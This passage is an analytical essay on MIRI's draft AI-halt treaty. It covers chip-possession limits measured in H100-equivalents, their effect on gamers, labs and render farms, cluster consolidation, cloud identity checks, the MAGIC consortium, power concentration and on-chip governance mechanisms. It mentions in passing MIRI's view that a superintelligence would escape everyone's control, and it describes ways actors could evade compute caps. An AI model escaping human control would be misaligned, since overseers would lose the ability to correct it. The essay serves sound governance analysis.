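They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 does about 1,980 TFLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. They also assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. For 16 H100s and the 10²² threshold:

10²² ÷ (16 × 1,980 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A person with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the monitored band in about a week. The threshold for the ban on new models is a hundred times higher, so the same chips would need two years to reach it. MIRI says that a run of that length would be unprecedented and might be detected.

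At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. The possession limit therefore makes the ban on training large new models physically hard to break, but the ban on heavily retraining existing models would depend much more on people obeying the law.

It also works less well for newer chips, because an H100-equivalent is loosely defined. Three of NVIDIA's Rubin chips count as about 12 H100s at 16 bits, so they would be legal. But at 8 bits they are much faster than 16 H100s, and on the same assumptions they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 440 days. If the treaty used the Rubin's TPP at 8 bits, an owner could have only one Rubin.

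### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s, including the match with the training thresholds. They think that training on this scale probably poses minimal risk if the ban on research works. They also want to leave hobbyists and consumers alone, and very few individuals own $500,000 worth of H100s. The commentary on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles.

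They don't set the limit lower because a lower one would be harder to enforce. They consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. They call a limit of 16 "challenging", and MIRI's later post says that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The limit they chose is therefore already lower than they think a government could dependably enforce.

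The number could also change. Scher and colleagues say it might have to come down to eight, which would halve the number of gaming cards an owner is allowed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the number immediately for up to thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

### What counts as a cluster

The draft calls anything above the limit a covered chip cluster: "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips belong to a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

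- They are in the same physical location.
- The total bandwidth between the separate machines is above 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the speed of an ordinary home connection would not by itself mean that a gamer's computer counted as linked to someone else's.

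The test of location is much easier to meet. The draft doesn't define it, but one of its examples of a covered cluster is three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". If the building is the unit, it doesn't seem to matter whether the chips exchange data or have the same owner. An apartment block where 38 residents each had an RTX 5090 would technically qualify, as would a shop with 38 of them in boxes, though neither is a plausible target. A real treaty would need a better definition, probably one based on who controls the chips.

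In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed also covering clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s. Clusters of RTX 4090s or 5090s would reach the limit on computing speed first.

### The limit in gaming cards

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is 253,440 TPP, and dividing that by a card's TPP gives the number of cards allowed. For the RTX 5090, the maximum is 37. An RTX 4090, at 330 TFLOP/s, has a TPP of 5,280, so 48 of them total exactly 253,440. The rule applies only above the limit, so 48 would be legal on that figure, but 49 would not, and even 48 would exceed the limit if each card were 0.1% faster.

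These counts assume the gaming cards' faster mode, which keeps running totals in 16 bits. With 32-bit totals, the cards run at half the speed, and the limit would be 75 RTX 5090s or 96 RTX 4090s. The only bit length in the draft's TPP formula is that of the numbers being multiplied, so the faster mode and its lower count seem to apply.

At launch prices, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000. That is a lot to spend on a hobby but a normal sum for a small business, and it is far below the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues use to show how few people would be affected.

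By the measure in MIRI's draft treaty, it takes three RTX 4090 gaming cards to match one H100. Supporters of chip regulation sometimes make the gap sound wider. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the H100 as very different from consumer hardware and asks whether anyone could combine "hundreds of smaller chips" to equal one. The post is right that slow connections and small memories hold weaker chips back, but the draft makes no allowance for those limits when counting an owner's gaming cards.

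MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to 48 to 160 such machines.

### Five owners under the draft

The table applies the limit to some typical owners and also shows the book's lower figure for comparison. The chip collections are invented, but the speeds are those of real chips.

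| Owner | Hardware | H100-equivalents | Above 16? | Above 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 1 RTX 5090 | 0.4 | No | No |
| Hobbyist | 8 RTX 5090s | 3.4 | No | No |
| University lab | 16 H100s in two servers | 16.0 | No | Yes |
| Render farm | 100 RTX 4090s | 33 | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming café | 50 RTX 5090s | 21 | Yes | Yes |

**The gamer** would have nothing to declare, with one possible exception. The draft covers chips networked to perform workloads together if they could be configured for AI, even when the workload itself isn't AI. Some gamers lend their cards overnight to volunteer projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on thousands of home computers. Read literally, the draft would treat the whole project as one covered cluster, though a sensible technical body would presumably grant an exemption.

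**The hobbyist** could add 29 more cards without exceeding the possession limit. The training thresholds are more likely to be a problem. At 50% utilisation, eight RTX 5090s reach 10²² FLOP in about five weeks at 8 bits, or about ten at 16 bits, though the slow links between gaming cards would make training take longer. Scher and colleagues are probably right that nobody does this by accident, but a serious amateur could do it on purpose to train a harmless model, and would then need the two governments' inspectors on the premises. In practice, that person would have to rent time at a declared facility.

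The limit is tightest for university labs. According to MIRI, 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a well-funded lab's cluster. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would reach the limit exactly and still be legal. If a student added a desktop computer with an RTX 5090, the room would have 16.4 H100-equivalents and the university would have to declare the chips. It would also have to declare them if two labs with a combined 24 H100-equivalents shared a building.

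**The render farm** is far over the limit, and using the cards only for animation wouldn't exempt it, for the same reason as with the 40-card studio. But its use could affect how closely inspectors watched it, because Scher and colleagues would have the technical body adjust its checks to how likely each cluster is to be used for AI.

The gaming café seems to fall under the rule only because its machines are in one room. Separate customers use them to play separate games, and the connections between them carry little more than the players' moves. The draft's reference to "effective" computing capacity might give the owner a legal argument, but the draft then defines capacity as the sum of the chips' TPP. With 50 RTX 4090s, the café would exceed the limit by less than one H100-equivalent, and with cards half as fast it would be well below it.

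Selling 13 of the 50 cards would bring the café below the limit. The draft forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rule, but Scher and colleagues don't say whether this covers an owner who gets rid of some hardware in good faith. Without such a sale, the café would have to accept monitoring or move the cards to a facility where customers could use them only remotely.

I would not read the café as evidence that MIRI wants to regulate gaming.

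Scher and colleagues say they set the bound high enough to keep regular people from breaking the rules, so it looks like an oversight that a café would break them just by operating. Dropping the location test for machines that don't work together would be one easy fix.

### Would a gaming card count as an AI chip?

For someone with a single card, the number 16 matters less than the definition of an "AI chip". Scher and colleagues define AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, but they also include GPUs, without distinguishing between kinds, and any other hardware that people could effectively repurpose. They leave a more precise definition to an unwritten annex.

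That annex matters because the draft also regulates chips outside large clusters. Every sale of an AI chip would need authorisation and tracking, though the technical body would normally approve sales within member countries. The United States and China could limit how many AI chips factories made each year. Monitors would follow each new AI chip until somebody installed it in a declared cluster. If RTX 5090s counted as AI chips, this last rule would prevent anyone from selling a new one to a gamer, even though the draft lets people keep small unmonitored collections of chips.

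The commentary suggests a narrower meaning. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a costly type that gaming cards don't have. They ask governments only for "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and decline to require registration of every chip. Three RTX 5090s sold together would exceed that threshold, but a single one would not. This is much less monitoring than Yudkowsky's proposal to "Track all GPUs sold".

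A contributor to the book's draft treaty was less reassuring in an online discussion. A reader complained that the book's website compared H100s with consumer CPUs, and said the rules would affect gaming GPUs first. The contributor agreed that top consumer GPUs are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, and expected desktop GPUs marketed for AI to count as AI chips and be controlled. The contributor thought it would be "not so bad if we have to ban top of the line consumer GPUs", but that banning consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible.

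The remark was about what the world could do without, and the draft contains no such ban. The contributor also called these opinions weak and said that the team had mostly left the question to the future technical body. Still, at least one person who worked on the text regards the best gaming cards as expendable if necessary. Gamers who want an exemption would have reason to ask for it in the treaty.

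### Is sixteen too low?

One reader of the proposal objected that the limit is far too strict. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 16 H100s at 16 bits and 50% utilisation, a run of that size would take 1,981 years, far longer than any ban would last. Since such runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought a treaty could safely allow more chips. With a limit of about 64 H100s, it would still take 50 years to match the leading models, even if algorithms improved tenfold in the meantime.

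A member of the MIRI team replied that 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time, and that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. The reader wants to stop people from matching the largest existing models, while MIRI wants to stop them at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times less computation than those models used. The reader's allowance for better algorithms is also small. At the threefold yearly improvement MIRI cites, algorithms would improve tenfold in just over two years, although the research ban is meant to slow this.

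The limit on chips is proportional to the limit on training. If the treaty kept the two-year rule but banned training above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, people could have up to 160 unmonitored H100s, or about 378 RTX 5090s. The lab, the render farm and the café would then be exempt. At California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be 1,600 H100s. People who think a limit of 16 H100s is too low for small businesses are therefore objecting to the training cap.

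In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer such complaints by comparing the two possible mistakes. They write that if the limit is too low, a few people make less progress on interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, "everyone dies". They see no point in trying to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

The comparison is a good reason to leave a wide margin, but it can't determine the limit because it omits how likely a cluster of 17 or 64 H100s is to cause the disaster. Without that probability, the same reasoning would justify a limit of one chip, or none. MIRI stops at 16 because lower limits would be harder to enforce and would start to affect ordinary people. Those are sensible reasons, and they show that MIRI does weigh the drawbacks of a low limit. The reader who preferred 64 weighed the same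 drawbacks and chose a somewhat higher limit.

Another reader, commenting on MIRI's post, worried about the opposite mistake. This reader thought someone might be able to build a superintelligence with only 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take about 27 hours on one H100 or less than three days on an RTX 5090 at full speed. A government could then prevent it only by controlling individual gaming cards, which the reader considered very impractical. The reader concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit.

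## Moving computing power into supervised facilities

A limit of 16 H100s determines which chips need supervision, but not where they would go or who would supervise them. "Centralised control of computing power" can refer to three arrangements. Owners might have to keep their chips in buildings that inspectors monitor. Anyone who wanted a lot of computing power might have to rent it from a cloud company that checks its customers. Or governments might give one institution the sole right to build advanced AI.

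These proposals would affect different people. A requirement to keep chips in monitored buildings would change where an animation studio keeps its graphics cards, while identity checks would affect only customers who rent computing power. Restricting advanced AI to a single institution need not affect anybody's gaming cards, but it would end frontier work at every other laboratory.

### What Article V would require of a render farm

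Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers the move into monitored buildings. The agreement would bind governments, so the owner of the render farm in the earlier table (100 RTX 4090s, or 33 H100-equivalents) would deal mostly with national authorities, under whatever law the country passed to comply.

The government would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, it would have to send the Coalition Technical Body, the international staff coordinating the checks, a register of each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Officials from other member countries could inspect the facilities, accompany chips when they were moved and ask for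 records of who had held them.

The chips would remain their owners' property. A large data centre could stay where it is, under monitoring, but smaller collections of chips might have to move into a larger data centre, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. They are mostly right about render farms, because artists can upload a scene and download the finished frames. Losing on-site chips would be much worse for a gaming café, or for a hospital whose rules forbid it to send patient records off the premises.

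Inspectors would have to be able to reach every site a government declared, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country declared too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to use fewer. Governments would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers to make checks easier, although Scher and colleagues admit that this might not be worth the inconvenience.

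Monitoring inside the facility would be continuous. The technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check the declarations. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. That is affordable for a power plant or a data centre with 100,000 chips. At a render farm with 100 cards, two inspectors would probably cost more in a year than the cards, which sold for about $160,000 in total at launch. Small owners would therefore be the most likely to have to move their chips.

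Once the farm was on the register, the government would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved its chips, even within the country, and wait for the technical body's approval. In an emergency, the government could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. Broken cards would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction, and nobody could sell parts from them without permission. Otherwise an owner could report 20 cards as scrap and secretly use them elsewhere.

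These two rules are worded more broadly than their purpose requires. The duty to give notice applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", and neither rule mentions the 16-chip limit. If the unwritten annex classed an RTX 5090 as an AI chip, a student who sold a gaming PC to a friend might need to give two weeks' notice and get an international body's approval. A gamer couldn't sell the fans from a dead graphics card as spare parts. Scher and colleagues probably mean only chips in declared facilities, since they decline elsewhere to register every loose chip. Adding a few words to each rule would make that clear.

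The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but that bringing the chips together could take longer because the receiving facilities might need new buildings. They also describe a staged alternative, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, a further 30 days for those above 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller sites. This would give the smallest owners the most time to prepare, but it would also give more time to a government that wanted to cheat.

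The chips would be moved because inspectors can't reliably monitor today's chips from a distance, so they need to know where the chips are and be able to reach them. Scher and colleagues accept that better hardware might eventually make the move unnecessary. But they also want the chips together so that other countries could disable them if a treaty member tried to build a superintelligence. In the version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the stated aim is to make the chips easier to "destroy", which the November draft softens to "disable". A studio that moved its cards into a large data centre could therefore find them in a building that a foreign government had reason to attack, even if the studio had done nothing wrong.

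### Identity checks for people who rent

People who own no chips can rent them by the hour. Under the MIRI draft, rented chips in member countries would be monitored like any others. People in non-member countries would depend much more heavily on renting, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. Scher and colleagues would let them keep renting from data centres in member countries, but mention a ban as a possible further step.

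The United States has considered a much milder control, a know-your-customer rule like those that make banks check who their clients are. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed it in January 2024 under the president's emergency powers and two executive orders. President Trump issued the first order in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American cloud accounts. The second, the 2023 order on AI, has since been revoked. The rule was still a proposal in the latest listing in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024).

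Under the proposal, a cloud company would have to find out whether each new customer was a "US person", which includes citizens, permanent residents, American firms and anyone located in the country. It would also have to check the people who control a corporate customer or own at least a quarter of it. If the customer and all of these people were US persons, the rule would require nothing further for the account. For a foreign customer, the company would have to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to log in, then verify the customer's identity. It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

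The identity checks apply however little computing power a customer uses. The definition of a cloud service covers free trials and virtual private servers, so a student in Brazil renting one small server to host a website would have to prove their identity, while a student in Ohio would only have to show that the rule didn't apply. The rule covers only rented computing power, so neither student would need to report a graphics card at home.

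The law firm Akin explains in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule On* (2024) that cloud companies would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. The Commerce Department left the exact technical conditions to later notices. The rule would also let it restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries if it had reasonable grounds to think they were using American cloud services for hacking.

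Some cloud companies and their allies objected that the rule would be expensive, duplicate existing security measures and encourage honest AI developers to move to foreign cloud companies, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, doubted that identity checks would catch the most capable attackers. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts and remained undetected for a long time.

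Volt Typhoon is good evidence against relying on identity checks to stop spies. It matters less for a cap on training, because a large training run needs many chips for a long time and runs up a large bill. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for three days could perform at most about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at 8-bit precision. The cloud company could tell from the invoice, without looking at the customer's code, that this was below MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

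But the customer could rent another 1,000 chips from a different company, copy the partly trained model across and continue. At 50% utilisation, four such rentals in a row would take the run just past the cap, with nothing unusual on any single invoice. To prevent this, somebody would have to add up each customer's rentals across all the companies, which requires a reliable way to identify customers. The 2024 proposal would have provided this for foreign customers only, and it did not set a cap.

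The industry's point about customers leaving is strongest against a rule that only one country adopts. If every country with large data centres made the same checks, customers would have few other places to go. The United States is collecting some of the same information in a different way, through a November 2026 export rule. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires chip suppliers to ask about the customers of foreign data centres.

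### A single institution for advanced AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most literal form of centralisation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can.) One international institution would be allowed to train advanced AI, and its member countries would ban everyone else from doing so. They suggested limiting everyone else to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the separate treaty that Miotti drafted that year.

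Member countries would first make cloud companies block larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Cloud companies can't block laboratories that have their own data centres, so the plan would later add a directory of chips and export controls. It proposes no limit on how many chips a person may own and no restrictions on narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans or detect fraud. Gamers would not be affected, but OpenAI and its competitors would have to stop training new frontier models.

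Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the institution be run more like a weapons laboratory than a university. It would isolate its computers from the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, monitor their private lives and threaten them with prison for leaking secrets. Scientists who left could not work on similar projects elsewhere. It would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore. The institution would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, redesign them to be easier to understand and control, and move on to more capable ones only after proving the current ones safe. Member countries would share the scientific and economic benefits.

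Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly on research could be slower than many groups trying different approaches, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. They want the institution to be open to all countries, but expect it would have to limit who works on the most sensitive projects. They don't discuss whether governments would agree to the proposal.

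A reader of Miotti's treaty, which doesn't mention the consortium, thought that adding an exemption for it would defeat the purpose of the cap. The cap is needed because nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely, and this is as true of an international laboratory as of OpenAI. If exceeding the cap may be dangerous, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either, and if exceeding it is safe, countries will want to do so for their own projects. The reader also thought the exemption would be hard to defend politically, because people may accept a ban for everyone but are much less likely to accept one privileged group building a technology that could kill them all.

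This is a strong objection if the danger comes only from the technology. Hausenloy and colleagues think much of it comes from competition, which rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. A laboratory with no competitors could stop for five years without losing anything. If they are right, the exemption makes some sense, because the same training run could be less dangerous if the laboratory running it can take its time.

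Patience would help only if the institution stopped when it should. The institution would start above its own cap, because GPT-4 exceeded that cap, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe. Managers who applied the rule strictly might not get beyond the first stage for decades, but under pressure to produce the promised cures and profits, they might accept weaker evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would judge the proof or how member countries would vote on it, so it is hard to predict which would happen.

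MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would halt everybody, but one of its possible conditions for lifting the halt is the creation of a similar AI development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues would have governments solve alignment before setting up the project, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would set it up first and have it work on alignment.

### Who would decide

The two highest authorities in the MIRI draft are an Executive Council and a Director-General, who runs the technical body. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first. The council would set policy and the budget and approve inspections at short notice. It would also appoint the Director-General, for a four-year term renewable once, and could dismiss them. All members would have to agree to every new measure, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

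Scher and colleagues expect other powerful countries to negotiate for seats on the council, and deliberately don't specify which countries would get them. Until then, the council could invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. They argue that a small council can change the rules faster because fewer governments have to agree. They model it on the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, although that board has 35 member states.

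The Director-General could act even faster in an emergency, using a thirty-day power to change the 16-chip limit, the training caps and the boundaries of banned research without the council's prior approval. The council members' general veto might let the United States or China cancel a change sooner, but the draft doesn't explain how the veto and the emergency power interact.

If the Director-General halved the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, a university lab with 16 H100s that had complied with the rules would suddenly have an undeclared cluster. The 120-day period runs from the start of the agreement, and Article V provides no new period for later changes. The university could declare its chips quickly but could hardly move them, and the old limit might return after thirty days. An emergency change is much better suited to stopping a training run than to regulating who has which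 machines.

In the earlier version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a central agency would oversee each country's consolidation and monitor the declared data centres. The November draft gives the international staff a smaller role and leaves more of the checking to the United States and China, each using its own inspectors and intelligence services. This makes the system less dependent on one organisation and more dependent on two governments.

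### Would this concentrate too much power?

Scher and colleagues ask whether their own plan would enable authoritarianism, and concede that governments could abuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers.

Control of the facilities would give officials power over everyone who needs a lot of computing power, which is partly the purpose of the plan. A researcher who needed a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to ask for permission. One reader who favoured the draft expected safety researchers to petition the international body when they needed more chips, and thought it would build a data centre for them if independent experts agreed. That might work well, but it would make one body the gatekeeper for a whole field. Their power would have limits, since anybody could still own up to 16 H100-equivalents and use existing AI models.

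Critics also say that too few people would hold this power. Only two governments would have votes at the start, and a country with neither advanced AI nor much influence would have to accept rules that it couldn't change. This criticism is fair, though adding members to the council would reduce the problem. A larger council would make decisions more slowly, and more governments would be able to block them.

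Critics must also show that officials could use the power for something other than safety. This is easy to imagine under the draft, because Article IV doesn't require inspectors from either country to give a reason for refusing a training run. An American inspector could hold up a Chinese company's medical model to help an American competitor, and a Chinese inspector could do the same to an American company. Inspectors would also see training code and data, although the draft restricts copying and requires a record of who looked at what.

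The vetoes would prevent abuse between the two countries reasonably well, because China could block a measure that the United States aimed at it. They would do little to protect people inside either country from their own government. If the Chinese government used its new register of chips to find and shut down a dissident group's computers, Washington's veto over the technical body wouldn't help the group. Nor would China's veto help a company that the American government disliked and wanted to harass. The vetoes would also make restrictions hard to remove, since either country could refuse to change an outdated limit.

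MIRI responds that the present course is worse. Scher and colleagues argue that a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give governments time to design better institutions. They add that governments could limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, publishing how they use them and sharing control among several countries.

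The comparison with an unregulated race is persuasive if somebody could control a superintelligence. Officials who control data centres can do a lot of harm, but other governments, courts and voters can still oppose them. It may be impossible to oppose somebody who commands a superintelligence. MIRI considers this case unlikely, because it expects a superintelligence built with current methods to escape everyone's control. It can still make the argument without contradicting itself, because if it is wrong about alignment, it can oppose the race over who would win.

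Scher and colleagues also mention that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These examples help their case less, because they show that governments can obtain such powers, which critics don't dispute. People who worry about abuse could cite the surveillance as evidence for their side.

The reply is also incomplete, because an unregulated race is not the only alternative. Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside the leading companies and slow the companies down, without giving any government control of a studio's chips. MIRI can reply in part that if the companies eventually built an aligned superintelligence, a few people might still control it, although this would happen later and with more outsiders watching. Amodei would need to explain how embedded evaluators, or the laws that followed,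 could stop a company's leaders from using the superintelligence to take power.

MIRI's comparison with a race between private companies doesn't work against plans that keep the halt but spread power more widely. Governments could ban the same large training runs but require monitoring only above 1,600 H100s, the limit that matched California's threshold for frontier models. A small company could then take over the world with a superintelligence only if 1,600 chips were enough to build one. MIRI wants a lower limit because they might be enough, which is a safety argument that the comparison doesn't strengthen.

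Governments could also keep the limit of 16 but give smaller countries votes on the council, require inspectors to give reasons for refusing a training run, let owners appeal to an independent court, and make every restriction expire unless the members renewed it. Expiry dates would be risky because one country could end the halt by refusing to renew the restrictions. The other changes would mainly take time and money, and none would allow a private company to build a superintelligence.

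## Controls built into the chips

Scher and colleagues want chips kept in monitored buildings partly because inspectors can't reliably check today's chips remotely. If inspectors could remotely verify a chip's location and use, or if the chip could block prohibited uses, an animation studio with 40 gaming cards could keep them in its own machine room.

Researchers call these controls on-chip mechanisms. The term covers checks on a chip's location, reports of how much it computes, limits on how many other chips it can work with, and licences that disable the chip when they expire. An owner who didn't mind a location check might still object strongly to a chip that somebody else could switch off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari describes the main designs for each and rates how close they are to working.

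### Location verification

The leading method for locating a chip times its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a correct reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Timing replies to servers in other places narrows down the area.

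An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't send it early. To make a chip in China appear to still be in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device in Malaysia, so the method is only as secure as the key. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, think several dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

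The server can detect roughly where the chip is and that it is switched on, but not what it is computing. That may be enough to catch smugglers, but it is nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, because the server couldn't distinguish 38 RTX 5090s in one basement from 38 in separate flats across the same city.

The same method could work on a gaming card with a well-protected key and an internet connection. But people leave gaming PCs switched off for months, so a card's failure to respond would prove very little.

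### Usage reporting

A chip can also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power, and a government could require owners to report the totals. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter chips but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging.

The totals are also hard to interpret because each chip records only its own share of a training run. A regulator would have to add up the reports from every chip involved without counting any work twice. The regulator also could not tell from a count of operations whether a chip was training a model or rendering animation.

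Software can often infer from a chip's pattern of activity whether the chip is being used to train AI. In tests that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. If its error rate were the same for training and other work, it would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 rendering jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work.

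A report giving only a yearly total would reveal little about a chip's owner, but hourly readings from a home computer would show when the owner was in and playing games, which raises questions of privacy law. Yonadav Shavit's proposal for checking training runs would monitor a developer's work much more closely, with chips periodically saving copies of the model's parameters and recording digital fingerprints of them for inspectors to check.

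A gaming card could carry a meter, but a single card's reading would hardly matter. An RTX 5090 running at half its 16-bit speed for four hours a day would take nine years to reach even the lowest training threshold in the MIRI draft. The regulator would have to know which cards were working together, and a simple meter doesn't record that.

### Limits on linking chips into clusters

A manufacturer could hinder large training runs by making chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, authorised in advance, and more slowly with everything else. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses a limit of 1 GB/s on links outside the group, an idea from a US Commerce Department request for comment.

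At that speed, sending the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model (140 GB) would take more than two minutes, compared with about a sixth of a second over the H100's NVLink connection. A large training run involves many exchanges, so the delays would make training impractical with ordinary methods.

This would be the most private of the four mechanisms, because the chip wouldn't have to report anything. But developers are learning to train with much less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing.

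This approach is a poor fit for gaming cards. Cards in the same machine exchange data through the PCIe slot, which also carries everything a game sends to the card. Slowing the slot from 128 GB/s to 1 GB/s would spoil many games. Limiting only the traffic between cards would require a way to identify data bound for another card, even when it passed through the computer's main memory first.

### Licences that expire

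A licensed chip works for a set time or a set number of operations and then needs permission to continue. The licensing authority signs a digital message, and the chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built in. Without a valid licence, the chip slows down or stops. In one scheme that Ansari describes, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance, which would reduce an RTX 5090 from 419 TFLOP/s to about 4.

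James Petrie has designed circuits to enforce a licence, with up to 10,000 small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block controls some circuitry that the chip needs, so an owner couldn't get round the licence by disabling one of them. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors to a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion, so they would take up very little room.

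An authority that licensed chips one by one would know which chips were in use, and could refuse to renew a licence or demand other information first. The mechanism could work on gaming cards, but then a gamer's card would stop running games if the authority made a mistake or the owner went too long without renewing. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shut-off is political, because many states won't accept somebody else being able to shut off their chips.

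In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that industrial-scale AI chips should keep running only if three international bodies all signed a new authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't stop one company's chips and leave a rival's running. By refusing to sign, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, and would turn to this plan only if making people legally liable for harm from AI proved too weak.

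Buterin's plan is good for privacy, because a chip would only have to receive a public message. It would also protect the studio from an official with a grudge. But it couldn't punish one violator without stopping everyone, and each of the three bodies would have a veto over most of the world's AI computing. A cyberattack that closed one office for a week could have the same effect as a decision to pause AI. Ansari rates this general kind of shared control as speculative and lists an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems.

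### A second processor in a sealed case

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a device called a flexHEG that could perform all these functions. The AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second, "guarantee" processor, and everything going into or out of the chip would pass through that processor. If anybody tried to open the case, a separate system would erase the secret keys and could also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

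The guarantee processors in different machines could exchange encrypted records and produce a single verified statement, such as that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train. The statement wouldn't have to reveal the exact figure or anything else about the model. If the studio's cards had such processors, the studio could show that it hadn't trained a large model, and no inspector would need to see its unreleased film.

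The processor's software would be changeable, so governments could respond to new dangers without waiting for new chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might have to install an update every three months or so, and block the chip if it did not. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner alone or a group of states could have the power to change the rules. Owners would have good reason to worry, because a studio that bought a chip under one set of rules could find it much more restricted after an update. The studio could at least read the new rules, because the design would be open source.

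Petrie and colleagues propose flexHEGs for data-centre chips, not gaming cards. They say flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI, and they list this as a limitation.

### How close the mechanisms are to working

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, including administrative ones such as customer checks and inspections. These are the ratings for the designs that would go into chips:

| Mechanism | Rating | What the rating means |
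|---|---|---|
| Location by timing, in software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location with strong protection against tampering | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
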